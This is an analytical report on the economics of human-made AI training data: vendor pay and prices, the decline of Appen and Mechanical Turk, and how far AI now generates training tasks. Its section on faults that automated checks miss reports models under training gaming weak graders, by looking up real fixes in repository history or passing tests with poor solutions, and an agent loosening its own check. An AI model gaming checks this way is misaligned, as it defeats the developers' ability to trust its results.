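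Other reports describe larger cuts but are less reliable. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week, citing an investigation from December 2025, reports that effective pay on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance workers, fell from about $50 to about $20 an hour. Capital Brief's *'Slap in the face'* reports that contractors for the older labelling company Appen accused it of cutting rates by up to 90%. One translator's pay fell from $24 an hour to $3. Neither report establishes that the work stayed the same.

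A vendor can also cut pay without changing the advertised rate. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task. Workers got nothing for tasks that ran over, and the project's workforce tripled at the same time. If a contractor on $60 an hour goes unpaid for one task in four, the real rate is $45. Most of the evidence consists of advertised rates, which wouldn't reflect this cut.

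A cut in contractors' wages doesn't necessarily lower the price developers pay for data. If Mercor pays its contractors 24% less but charges Meta the same, Mercor keeps a larger margin.

### Models that outgrow their teachers

Even at the same hourly pay, a task costs more if the expert needs longer to write one that the newest model fails. In autumn 2025, The Information described a linguistics expert who could write three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 couldn't solve, but only one or two that GPT-5 couldn't solve.

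An expert who works 20 hours a week at $80 an hour costs $1,600 a week. If the expert completes 3.5 tasks a week, each costs about $460, but at 1.5 tasks a week, each costs about $1,070. The cost per task more than doubles even though the expert's hours and pay stay the same.

In mathematics, it may be even harder to write problems that models can't solve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, but the latest version of ChatGPT gives him the answer in half an hour, Dagens PS reports.

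These two people work in fields where a task can be a short question with a definite answer, which suits current models well. Experts in other fields can still make a task harder by making it longer or messier. In its listing for business operations, Mercor asks people to write up a real problem from their own work, with its constraints and numbers, and a reference answer. They may also have to judge whether a model's recommendation would stall once real staff and suppliers were involved. This work requires experience that a clever student wouldn't have, and it takes longer than ranking two chatbot answers.

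Sources disagree about whether suitable experts are scarce. Foody says that AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. A founder quoted by Barber and Denain said that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the difficult part is managing them and checking their work. The two accounts are about six months apart, and Foody benefits if people think his product is in short supply.

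Both could be right. Finding a lawyer who wants extra income is easy, but finding one who can write a contract-dispute task that the newest model gets wrong, with a scoring guide that holds up when checked, may be hard. Mercor says it accepts only 1–2% of applicants, according to Bianet, so it has no general shortage of them. It also has to watch the people it hires, because some have used AI to do the reviewing it pays them for, its spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal.

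If demand were three to four times supply, rates should climb quickly. The unchanged top rate for doctors suggests that the shortage isn't that severe across whole professions, unless Mercor is keeping its rates fixed and making customers wait. A shortage limited to the best people in each field would fit the evidence better, because it would produce a few very high offers, such as $400 an hour for a lawyer, while the ordinary range barely moved.

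The blogger andersonbcdefg expects this to hurt the vendors eventually. If only someone like Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, can still teach a model anything, a developer can contact him directly instead of going through a marketplace. Fields would reach that point at different times, so a developer might stop buying linguistics questions years before it stops buying hospital pharmacy tasks.

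### The quality-adjusted price

A quality-adjusted price has to hold difficulty constant, either at a fixed level or relative to the newest model. A linguistics question that o3 couldn't answer has almost certainly become cheaper to produce, since better models can help write and check it, but it has also become nearly worthless to a developer whose new model answers it correctly every time. Questions that the newest model can't answer have probably become more expensive, because they get harder each year and experts need more hours for each one.

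The second meaning is more relevant to a data bottleneck, because a model can learn only from tasks it sometimes fails. A rise in that price is some evidence of persistent scarcity, but the price would also rise during a transition in which models take over the easier work and leave the hardest to people. Distinguishing the two would require prices for a single kind of work over several years, and none seem to be public.

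Pay for routine work has more likely fallen than risen, as the transition reading predicts, though the best evidence comes from one project at one company. Expert rates within a profession look flat or slightly higher over most of 2026, but nine months is too short to tell the readings apart.

All of this rests on little evidence. The usual range for task prices spans a factor of ten, comes from anonymous interviews conducted at a single time, and doesn't separate exclusive from shared sales. Most of the pay figures are from advertisements or are averages from one vendor. These figures are compatible with task prices having either doubled or halved since 2024.

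## How earlier booms in data labelling ended

Companies paid people to label data for machine learning long before chatbots existed, and some of those older markets have shrunk. AI was one cause, but customers also cut budgets, changed vendors and dropped projects. Total spending on human data has still grown, because developers kept wanting new kinds of it.

### Labels for a few cents

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005. Customers posted tiny jobs, such as saying whether a photo contained a dog, and approved workers did them for a few cents each. *Feeding the machine*, a feature The Verge ran in late 2025, credits the site with enabling the huge datasets that proved in the early 2010s that machine learning could work. But Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists surveys, content moderation and government work among the jobs she and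 others did there. The site's growth or decline is therefore only a rough measure of demand for training data.

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026, and the site's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that it closed permanently on 30 September. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), the company gave no reason beyond an "assessment". Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser, said the site had been declining for years because Amazon put little into it while workers left for rivals. Amazon tried to reposition it in 2018 as a labelling tool for AI training, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* recounts, but AI developers now tend to use vendors with vetted experts.

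AI probably hurt the site too. A 2023 study estimated that up to 46% of its workers on one job, summarising research abstracts, used AI models to do it. That job suits language models unusually well. Still, customers who paid for a person's summary and got a chatbot's could have paid less by using the chatbot themselves.

The site lasted 21 years, but the work was in strong demand for only part of that time. Amazon doesn't seem to have published the site's revenue, so outsiders can't say when revenue peaked. Some insurance and travel companies still relied on the site when Amazon announced the closure.

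### Boxes around stop signs

Self-driving cars have to recognise other cars, pedestrians and signs, and developers trained them on images in which people had marked these objects. Scale AI first grew by doing this work. *Feeding the machine* reports that workers on its platform Remotasks drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones with semi-automated software, so software did part of the job from early on.

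Automation then went further, though there is little evidence of how this affected demand for human labellers. In 2021 Tesla presented software that labelled road footage automatically, and in June 2022 Bloomberg reported that the company had dismissed about 200 people from an office where many employees labelled data. But Tesla was also cutting jobs elsewhere at the time, so the dismissals may have had little to do with the software.

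Vendors still expected growth. Appen's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists computer vision and self-driving cars among three sources of growth in its market. It also describes Appen's investment in Mindtech, which generates artificial images of situations that are hard to film. Appen expected those images to supplement real ones. There seem to be no public figures for carmakers' spending on labelling, so it isn't clear that the total ever fell.

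By 2024 Scale itself had moved on to selling chatbot ratings. It still organised huge numbers of workers in the same way, but for new customers.

### Appen's rise and fall

Appen is the best-documented case because it is listed on the Australian stock exchange and has to publish audited accounts. Most of its revenue came from "relevance" work, in which people judge whether a search result or advertisement suits what a user typed. Its annual revenue grew from around US$60 million in 2015 to more than US$440 million in 2021.

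Growth was fastest before the pandemic. Appen's *High Performance Underpinned by Strong Organic Growth* (2020) reports a 47% increase for 2019, partly from buying Figure Eight, another labelling company. By 2020, relevance work made up 90% of revenue. In that year's results, Appen (2021) called this work "less amenable to automation and insourcing" and expected it to remain the core of the business.

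| Year | Revenue (US$) | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $414M | | Relevance work grows 15% |
| 2021 | $447M | +8% | Large customers start favouring projects unrelated to advertising |
| 2022 | $389M | −13% | Advertising weakens and customers cancel projects |
| 2023 | $273M | −30% | Work for large US customers keeps shrinking |
| 2024 | $234M | −14% | Google leaves in March |
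| 2025 | $231M | −1.5% | China grows 75% and the rest of the business shrinks |
| 2026 | $270–300M | +17% to +30% | Company forecast |

(The 2020 figure is converted from Australian dollars at Appen's own average rate. The 2021 figure comes from The Motley Fool (2022).)

The downturn began with advertising. Appen (2021) reported that its revenue fell 2% in the first half of 2021 as the big American technology companies moved money to new products. Of the 100 projects it started for them in those six months, 97 were unrelated to advertising. When revenue fell in 2022, Appen blamed weak advertising and cost-cutting, and told shareholders that the core AI technology in its customers' products had not fundamentally changed.

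Appen had an obvious motive to deny that its product was becoming obsolete, but the timing supports its denial, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. Language models could explain more of the 30% drop in 2023, because they can attempt tasks such as judging search results. Appen's accounts don't separate that cause from the others.

Most of the decline in Appen's revenue came before Google's departure, the best-known part of the story. Appen's *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024) disclosed that Google had brought in $82.8 million in 2023 and was ending its contract after a "strategic review". By then Appen's annual revenue had fallen by $174 million from its peak. In 2024, revenue from Google fell by about $69 million, while revenue from all other customers rose by about $31 million. Appen's *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025) attributes that rise largely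 to generative AI projects.

Generative AI work has replaced much of the revenue Appen recently lost. It grew from 22% of revenue in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to Appen's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), which also lists RL environments among the company's products. That is an increase of about $25 million, while revenue from other work fell by about $28 million, nearly half of it because Appen had lost Google as a customer.

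Most of Appen's recovery has come from China. Its *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026) attributes the growth there mainly to language-model projects. Outside China, revenue was $43.7 million in the first half of 2026, according to Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026). Five years earlier, services for the large American technology companies alone brought in $148.8 million in six months. Revenue outside China has therefore fallen by at least 71%, and the company still reports that traditional work is falling faster than new work is growing.

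Appen has been using AI to cut its own costs for years, but automation hasn't visibly reduced the workers' share of its revenue. Appen paid them about 61% of it in 2024, 60% in 2025 and 63% in the first half of 2026, close to the two-thirds that Mercor pays out. The mix of countries and projects changed over that time, which could hide automation within a single kind of work.

Customers kept buying human data after they stopped buying it from Appen. Appen's annual revenue fell by $213 million between 2021 and 2024. In 2024, Surge AI and Scale AI together sold about $2.1 billion, nearly ten times the drop in Appen's revenue. The two companies must already have had some of those sales in 2021, but Appen's lost revenue could explain only a small part of their 2024 total.

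Estimates of the whole market can't be used to measure the change, because they almost certainly count different things. Appen cites an estimate of about $5 billion for data labelling in 2022, and Contrary Research cites one of $3.8 billion for 2024. If the two were comparable, the market would have shrunk by about a quarter just as chatbots took off.

### From annotators to experts to environment builders

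After ChatGPT's release, developers wanted people to rate chatbot answers. General annotators could do much of this at first, but as the answers improved, judging medical advice increasingly required medical training. Surge AI grew by recruiting more selectively than Scale and paying around $30 an hour, according to *Feeding the machine*.

The demand for workers with credentials became clear in early 2024, when Scale asked Mercor, then a small recruitment company, for 1,200 software engineers. Developers wanted their chatbots to write code. After reinforcement learning had worked well on mathematics and code, they tried to extend it to law, finance and consulting, and vendors hired professionals to write scoring guides.

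A single guide can take ten hours or more, and people in the industry told The Verge that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of them per training run. At ten hours each and Mercor's later average of $111 an hour, 300,000 guides would cost about $333 million in pay alone, a third of what OpenAI expected to spend on data in 2025. That is hard to believe, so either orders that large are rare or most guides take much less than ten hours.

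The move to environments came soon after. By 2026, reinforcement learning made up more than half of Scale's training work, and Mercor was buying a start-up that designs environments. This changed who gets paid, because a doctor can write a medical scoring guide but a programmer has to build the hospital software used to train a model.

The clearest report of a developer replacing generalists with specialists concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had dismissed about 500 people from its annotation team, roughly a third of the total, and planned to expand its team of specialist "tutors" tenfold. This press report is based largely on internal messages, so it deserves less weight than Appen's accounts. It also doesn't establish that AI had taken over the generalists' work, since xAI may have wanted less of it. Because xAI employed these people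 itself, neither the cut nor the new hiring would appear in vendors' sales.

General annotation hasn't disappeared. When Mercor closed its Musen project two months later, it offered the workers very similar work at lower pay. Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, told The Verge that developers still buy the older types of data and that demand for them is "always increasing". Chen has a financial interest in saying so because he sells that data, but developers could plausibly want chatbot ratings for tone and style while also training on scoring guides for law.

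| Kind of work | When demand took off | Who did it | Signs of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple image and text labels | By the early 2010s | Anyone, for cents a task | Workers using AI by 2023; Mechanical Turk closes in 2026 |
| Road scenes | Later 2010s | Remote crowds with semi-automated software | Tesla's dismissals in 2022, cause unclear |
| Search and advertising ratings | 2010s | Large general crowds | Appen's revenue falls from 2022 |
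| Chatbot ratings | From late 2022 | Generalists, then people with subject knowledge | xAI's reported dismissals in 2025 |
| Code and expert answers | From early 2024 | Engineers and other professionals | None clear |
| Scoring guides and environments | By 2025 | Professionals and programmers | None clear |

### Temporary work, renewed demand

The transition reading fits part of this history. Work that once occupied huge crowds became less valuable, and vendors that depended on it declined. But these precedents are weaker evidence of automation than they first appear. Appen's revenue began falling because of advertising, and Mechanical Turk lost workers to rivals before AI could do most of their jobs.

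The persistent-scarcity reading fits the other part of this history, since developers have so far found a new use for people each time an older one faded. But those new uses came from new goals, and they don't imply that automation had failed at the earlier jobs. Carmakers needed labelled road scenes to build self-driving cars, and AI developers needed lawyers to train models for legal work.

New kinds of data work used to appear about five years apart, but since 2022 they have appeared every year or two. If AI still takes as long as before to take over each kind, people are now doing more kinds at once, so spending can boom without automation slowing.

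A generally capable model could break this pattern. Software trained on labelled road scenes can label more road scenes but can't rate advertisements, so developers needed human labellers again for every new product. A language model can at least attempt a new job as soon as someone thinks of it. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has written about demand for training data, told The Verge that if AI developers are right about where they're heading, the need for human data should fall as performance rises. In late 2025 he saw the opposite, with developers buying data for ever more specific uses. Mercor's growth since then suggests that this trend has continued.

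Vendors may also find it harder to keep recruiting more qualified workers. They moved from people who needed no qualifications to graduates and then to senior professionals, whose numbers are limited. But they can still give those professionals longer and messier tasks, so a shortage of more qualified people wouldn't by itself end the demand for human data.

Vendors could also lose sales because their customers run short of money. Five customers provided 80% of Appen's revenue, and a weak advertising market was enough to hurt the company. Foundation model developers provide about 91% of Mercor's revenue. If investors became less willing to fund those developers, vendors' sales might collapse while people were still better than AI at the work, and an observer could easily mistake the collapse for the end of the transition.

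A simple calculation gives a sense of how little the record can prove. Demand has been renewed about three times, with road scenes, chatbot ratings and expert work. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate of renewal as equally likely, puts the chance of another renewal after $n$ out of $n$ at

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

With three renewals in three rounds, the rule gives an 80% chance that the next round will bring another. The chance that all of the next three rounds will is 57%. The rule gives the same 80% to the rival prediction that the next kind of work will eventually shrink, if one accepts that work on simple labels, road scenes and search ratings all did.

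Even these numbers imply too much certainty, because the cases aren't independent. Google bought from both Appen and Scale, and Scale sold both labelled road scenes and chatbot ratings. More importantly, none of the earlier rounds began when AI could already do a good part of the new work. The record is a fair reason to expect developers to keep finding work for people over the next year or two. For predicting 2030, the record matters much less than how quickly AI systems learn to make tasks, scoring guides and environments themselves.

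## How much of the work AI already does

AI systems already do most of the work of making some kinds of training tasks, particularly those built from public code. They do much less when no program can check the answers, and people still catch faults that automated checks miss. The most detailed evidence comes from universities and developers of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they make tasks, and may well have automated more of the work.

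### How DeepSeek made 85,000 tasks

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 85,267 tasks of four kinds to train the model of the same name to do long jobs with tools.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools | AI-written |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real code | From the internet |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real notebook software | From the internet |
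| General jobs | 4,417 | AI-built | AI-written |

AI systems wrote the instructions for 64% of these tasks but built the environment for only 5%.

For the general jobs, an AI agent did nearly everything. It started from a category such as planning a trip, filled a database with information from the internet, and wrote tools to search it. It then proposed a simple task and wrote one program to solve it and another to check the solution. If the solution failed the check, the agent rewrote one of the programs until the solution passed. Then it made the task harder and repeated the steps. Finally, DeepSeek's model attempted each task 100 times, and DeepSeek kept the tasks it solved at least once.

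One example asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total. Finding such an itinerary means searching a huge number of combinations, but a short program can check a finished one.

Checking these tasks is much easier than solving them, so a model can write tasks that it usually fails. DeepSeek gave 50 of the general tasks to the model that had made them, and the model solved 12% at the first attempt. GPT-5 solved 62%, the most of any model tested. This is good evidence against the simple argument that a model can't produce useful training material for itself because it can't teach itself what it doesn't know. But the method works only where checking is easy, and checking a legal memo takes nearly as much knowledge as writing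 one.

DeepSeek also trained an early version of its model on the general tasks alone. This training improved the model's results on three outside tests of tool use, while training on search and code alone did not. DeepSeek calls the gains substantial but presents them only in a chart.

The software tasks relied on human work that DeepSeek didn't have to buy. It collected millions of problem reports and matching fixes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Programmers had already written the reports, fixes and tests, so an AI agent only had to install the software and get the tests running. DeepSeek kept an environment if the programmers' fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others. Few other professions publish their problems, answers and checks together, which helps explain why developers pay vendors for legal and medical tasks.

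### Six steps, unevenly automated

Making a task involves choosing what to teach, building the software, writing the task, solving it, writing the grader and checking for ways to cheat.

People still seem to make most of the choices about what to train models on. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained separate versions of a model for five areas, including search, office work and science, and then merged them. The team tested the merged model, found weaknesses such as trouble with unfamiliar agent software, and trained it further on demonstrations that targeted them. AI systems can help with this step, as in *Agent-R²* (2026), where a model picks out real work processes from web pages and turns them into plans for tasks. But one researcher told Barber and Denain that a very heavy user of a coding agent might be better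 than an AI researcher at finding what models can't yet do.

Choosing what to teach takes little time compared with the other steps, because one decision to teach expense reports can lead to thousands of tasks. People could keep making these decisions for years, and that work would still be a small share of the spending.

Automation has gone much further in building software, at least for coding tasks. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that downloads a public code project, installs everything the project needs and runs its tests. Improvements to the agent's tools raised its success rate from 16.5% to 57.2%, and the agent produced more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar process in which people step in only when the agent's attempt fails.

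A success rate of 57% is good enough when raw material is plentiful. To get 100,000 working environments, a developer needs about 175,000 attempts and can throw away the 75,000 failures. But a developer that wants a copy of one particular hospital's records system can't replace a failed copy with a different project, so someone has to repair it.

Anthropic said its AI could also clone business applications like Slack, The Information reported in October 2025. This is a company's claim about its own product, and it was about customers who might stop paying for such software. A copy used for training doesn't need to serve thousands of users, but it has to behave like the original in the unusual cases that a task might test.

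Nine months later, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, whose team, according to Foody, had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. The purchase suggests that good copies still had value, though Mercor may mainly have wanted the staff. Even 200 applications in two years is about two a week, which would be hard for a small team without a lot of AI-written code. AI may have made each copy much cheaper to build while still leaving a need for people who can tell which copies are good.

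AI systems now write large numbers of tasks. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes 15,096 tasks that require a model to use tools, all generated with open models on the researchers' own computers. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) surveys other systems, including SWE-smith, which makes tasks from existing code, and EnvScaler, which makes simulated tools, situations to use them in and rules for checking the result. The developers of JoyAI-LLM Flash used SWE-smith, then removed easy tasks by counting the lines and files each solution changed. This is a crude measure of difficulty, since a one-line fix can take a programmer all day to find.

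*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) controls difficulty more cleverly, by building a computer task one easy step at a time and then asking another agent to do the whole sequence. The leading agents succeeded on 18% of the tasks at the lowest of six difficulty levels and 4% at the highest. A long chain of easy steps tests reliability, but it doesn't require specialist knowledge. An expert might supply a task that is short but still hard, such as spotting a dangerous combination of drugs.

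Even highly automated systems often start from something people made. *SETA* (2026) describes a system that generates command-line tasks. It argues that hand-assembled collections are too small for large-scale reinforcement learning, but it bases its synthetic tasks on material people have validated. If this approach spreads, developers might buy a few hundred excellent tasks and have AI systems produce thousands of variations. Spending on people could then fall even though their work remained essential.

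Reinforcement learning reduces the need for people to solve tasks, because the model finds solutions by trial and error. Some tasks still need a reference answer, but AI agents can sometimes write it. For DeepSeek's web search tasks, one agent investigated an obscure subject and wrote a question with an answer, and several other agents tried to answer it. Another agent kept the question only if the first agent's answer was right and all the others were wrong. People are still useful for confirming that a problem can be solved when no available model can solve it.

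Graders are easy to automate for software, where tests already exist, and harder for professional work. Kourabi and Patel found in January 2026 that people still wrote most scoring guides. *Agent-R²*, published in November, describes a system in which Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus model writes the instructions, scoring guides and reference answers from real files. Another model then checks finished documents against them. So AI systems can produce every part of an office task, but a complete scoring guide may still reward the wrong things.

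### What an AI-made task costs

The best public accounts of costs come from the OpenSWE project. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that the team spent $891,000 building 45,320 coding environments, or about $20 each. It spent another $576,000 having models attempt the tasks and selecting those of suitable difficulty. Only about 9,000 environments met its standard, so the total of $1.47 million works out to about $163 per usable environment, eight times the cost of building one.

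The total may leave out the researchers' salaries, but $163 is just below the $200 that vendors usually charge at minimum for a task, and the data was good enough to train models that are strong for their size. The larger of the two models fixed 66.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software projects. The training also raised mathematics scores by up to 12 points, so some of what the models learned applied outside programming.

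Simpler material is far cheaper. Xie and colleagues report an average of 60 cents for each recorded solution. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes 500 synthetic web environments that took about 18 million tokens in total to generate, check and repair. At $15 per million tokens, the price Erdil and colleagues used to estimate training costs, they would cost about $270, or 54 cents each.

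| Material | Cost per unit |
|---|---|
| Synthetic web environment, *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* | about $0.54 |
| Recorded solution on a computer, Xie and colleagues | $0.60 |
| Coding environment before selection, *daVinci-Env* | about $20 |
| Coding environment after selection, *daVinci-Env* | about $163 |
| Task from a vendor, early 2026 | usually $200–2,000 |

These products differ too much for the table to show how much automation saves on any one of them. A developer that can make a coding task for $163 has little reason to buy a similar one for $1,000, so vendors presumably sell mostly material that developers find harder to generate. Developers can therefore spend heavily on vendors even though synthetic tasks cost little. Barber and Denain point out that making tasks in-house also lets developers avoid a vendor's margin and keep their training priorities secret.

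### Automation inside the vendors

Foody wrote in November 2026 that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries. Those salaries almost certainly exclude pay for the experts who make Mercor's data, so the ratio doesn't show that machines have taken over most of the business.

Mercor pays its experts $4 million a day, or more than $1 billion a year. Spending three times that on AI models would take more than $3 billion a year, which is more than its entire gross run rate from customers in October.

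A rough estimate based on staff alone is more plausible. Mercor says it has more than 400 employees. If 400 people earn an average of $200,000 to $300,000 (an assumption, not a reported figure), salaries come to $80–120 million a year and inference to three times that, or $240–360 million. The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* reports that contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills. At October's run rate, that is $1.8–2.1 billion a year. Mercor would then spend only 11 to 20 cents on inference for each dollar it pays contractors, and people would account for about 84–90% of the combined cost of contractors, staff and inference.

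AI could be doing much more of the work than its share of costs suggests. The $111 that Mercor pays for an average hour of expert time would buy more than seven million tokens at $15 per million. But Foody says the spending has made Mercor's own team better at their jobs, so some of it probably pays for programming, recruitment and administration. None of this shows how much expert work AI has replaced.

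Mercor (2025) says that the experts hand routine work to AI agents and concentrate on what AI can't do reliably. A task that Mercor sells as expert-made may therefore include a good deal of machine work. For example, if an agent's help cuts the time an expert takes to write a scoring guide from ten hours to six, the guide needs 40% less human time, but a customer would still call it human data.

Micro1 is going further with some products and moving towards automated production of synthetic data, such as video descriptions made without human involvement, according to Inc. Russia's account of a TechCrunch report. In January 2026, Mercor was still advertising up to $45 an hour for people to caption videos, so this is a fairly clear case of AI taking over work that vendors had recently paid people to do. The report doesn't give the share of micro1's revenue that comes from automated data.

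The 80–90% gross margin on micro1's ready-made data is weaker evidence of automation, because selling the same data repeatedly could be enough to produce it. Suppose people make a dataset for $67 and one customer pays $100 for it. The margin is 33%, the same as Mercor's. If four customers each pay $100, the margin is 83%, and with seven it is 90%, even though people did all the work.

### Human-made against machine-made tasks

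The most useful experiment would train one copy of a model on expert-written tasks and another on AI-written tasks, with equal spending or computing power. The best-known results come from experiments that used only one kind of task.

Mercor's evidence for expert work is its own case study, dated February 2026, of a training run with the company Applied Compute. Mercor claims that training on 874 expert-labelled tasks nearly doubled a model's first-attempt success. The tasks came from 50 simulated workplaces and covered investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Applied Compute trained GLM 4.6, the open model that Surge AI also used, for one pass through the tasks, then tested it on APEX-Agents, Mercor's own benchmark of 480 tasks. The benchmark shared no tasks or workplaces with the training set.

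The model initially solved 3.8% of the 480 tasks, or about 18. "Nearly doubled" therefore means it solved at most about 18 more, and it still failed more than 92% of the tasks at the first attempt. Its success rate in corporate law tripled, and Mercor says the steady improvement during training suggests more data would have helped further. The result is a sign that a small amount of expert material can be useful. At $200 to $2,000 per task, the training set would have cost about $175,000 to $1.75 million.

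But Mercor sells this material, and the case study describes no comparison with machine-made tasks. The model might have improved as much with 874 synthetic tasks in banking and law, or from practice on long office tasks of any kind. Mehta and colleagues' run at Surge AI didn't answer this question either. DeepSeek's experiment tested synthetic tasks but not expert-made ones.

One indirect comparison favours human data. *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025) presents AutoPlay, a system that explores an application and writes tasks based on what it finds. Agents trained on these tasks improved on tests of phone and desktop use without human-labelled data. On the desktop test, however, they did worse than another agent, UI-TARS. The paper's explanation is that UI-TARS probably benefited from carefully selected human-labelled data. This is a reasonable guess, and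 the researchers have no interest in promoting human data, but the agents may have differed in other ways too.

By contrast, *K2-Horizon* is evidence that a team can get far with automated production. The team used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training and released programs that can regenerate the material used in later training. Its largest model ranks first or second among five open models on most tests of coding and agent work, although it is smaller than most of the others. The model's main weakness is expert-level science, which might reflect a lack of specialist material or the model's smaller size.

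Synthetic data also depends partly on the human work that went into the model producing it. For example, a model may have learned to write sound scoring guides from thousands that its developer paid lawyers to write. A team that uses this model for free may then need no lawyers of its own. An open developer's success with synthetic data is therefore weaker evidence about how much human data the leading developers can do without.

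Computing costs weaken the advantage of machine-made tasks, as they do for cheap tasks in general. Suppose a machine-made task costs $P_m$, a human-made one costs $P_h$, and training on either uses $C$ of computing. For the same total budget, machine-made tasks win if each one improves the model by more than this fraction of what a human-made one does:

$$\frac{P_m + C}{P_h + C}$$

If the machine-made task costs $163, the human-made one costs $1,000, and computing adds $100 to each, the machine-made task needs to be only 24% as useful to provide the same benefit per dollar. The threshold rises to 43% with $480 of computing per task and 75% with $2,400. This calculation assumes that the benefits of separate tasks add up, which overstates the value of large collections of similar tasks.

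### Faults that automated checks miss

Flaws in a task can affect the behaviour a model learns. If a copied travel site has a broken price filter, a model trained on it might learn to ignore price filters. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained about buggy, AI-written copies, which carry this risk.

Automated checks can miss even basic faults. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* warns that a simple check may accept an environment because a command finished without an error, even though the intended tests never ran. DeepSeek's stricter check, which requires a real fix to turn a failing test into a passing one, would catch many such cases.

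That safeguard isn't available when the same AI agent writes both the answer and the check, as in DeepSeek's general tasks. The agent can make the two agree by correcting the answer or by loosening the check. If the check for the trip to Hangzhou doesn't cover repeated restaurants, an itinerary with the same restaurant every night will pass. Trying each task 100 times removes most impossible tasks, along with some that are merely very hard (a task with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts). It doesn't solve the problem of lenient checks, because they make a task easier to pass and so more likely to survive.

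Models under training are good at finding such weaknesses. A coding environment may contain the project's later history, including the real fix, so a model can look up the answer instead of working it out. A model can also write a badly designed solution that passes every test, and a grader that only runs the tests will accept it. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this exploitation of weaknesses as their main concern about quality, even though models had become less likely to cheat over the previous year.

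AI systems can do much of the checking of training environments. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* found that agents trained in environments that models had checked and repaired did better on outside websites than agents trained in the unchecked versions. However, a second AI check may miss the same faults as the first.

Suppose an AI system drafts 10,000 tasks, of which 3,000 have faults. A check catches 80% of the faulty tasks and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. That leaves 7,250 tasks, of which 600, or 8.3%, are faulty. A second check that is just as accurate but makes unrelated mistakes would cut the faulty share to 1.9%. If the second check comes from the same model and misses the same 600 tasks, the share stays above 8% however often the developer repeats it. Human review is valuable here partly because people tend to make different mistakes from models.

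*MCPMark* (2025), a test of how well models use common software tools, combined people and agents because building the tasks with either alone proved difficult. Experts reviewed each other's work on all 127 tasks, outsiders had a month to find problems, and the team rechecked any task that no model had solved. Few developers could afford this much review for 100,000 training tasks, though a training set can tolerate more errors than a benchmark can.

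Hiring people doesn't guarantee quality. If contractors hand their checking to a language model, as some of Mercor's have done, the buyer pays for human review and gets a second AI check with the same blind spots. This is one reason Barber and Denain's interviewees found quality control harder than recruiting experts. Developers are therefore also paying vendors to supervise contractors, and the price of that supervision may be the last to fall.

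Human review can make up most of the cost once everything else is automated. Half an hour of an expert's time at $111 an hour costs about $55. If an expert spent that long on each of OpenSWE's $20 environments, review would account for nearly three-quarters of the total cost. If automated checks were reliable enough for the expert to review only one environment in ten, that share would drop to 22%.

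## Other reasons the spending could grow

Data vendors can sell more even if data has not become scarcer. New kinds of customers may enter the market, developers may copy their rivals' purchases, and buyers with plenty of investors' money may not scrutinize what they order.

### Who Mercor's customers are

There are conflicting accounts of Mercor's growth. One attributes it to application developers, which build products on other companies' models, and to large companies outside the AI industry. But the leaked documents The Information obtained show that foundation model makers provided about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026.

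The documents are the better evidence. Mercor's half-yearly revenue was $614 million, up about $434 million from an average of about $180 million in 2025. Other customers, namely application developers and large companies, brought in 9% of the $614 million, or about $55 million. Even if Mercor had no such customers in 2025, they explain at most 13% of the growth.

The other account could still be right about the months since June, when Mercor's run rate rose by another $1 billion. If all of that increase came from customers that don't make foundation models, they would now provide 39% of revenue. That would be a large change in four months and well ahead of Mercor's plans. The company expects AI start-ups and Fortune 2000 companies to bring in more revenue than foundation-model makers by 2028, and expects the model makers' share to fall below a third by 2030, according to 茄子. Its fundraising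 documents list Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers.

Investors worry about Mercor's dependence on a few buyers, so it has a reason to forecast a wider mix of customers. Foody was already betting on large companies in October 2025, when about a dozen big AI developers provided most of the revenue, according to TBPN Digest's *Mercor raises $350M Series C at $10B valuation* (2025). Eight months later, the companies he was betting on accounted for at most 9% of sales.

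The 91% also includes newer developers, such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. A new developer may need many of the tasks that OpenAI bought a year earlier, so vendors' sales can grow even if no single developer buys more. The share that comes from these newer developers isn't public.

Sales to ordinary companies are weaker evidence about the data bottleneck than sales to AI developers. If a bank pays Mercor to test an agent that reviews loan applications, it wants to know whether it can trust the agent, so its order is little evidence of what limits the next frontier model.

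### Chinese developers

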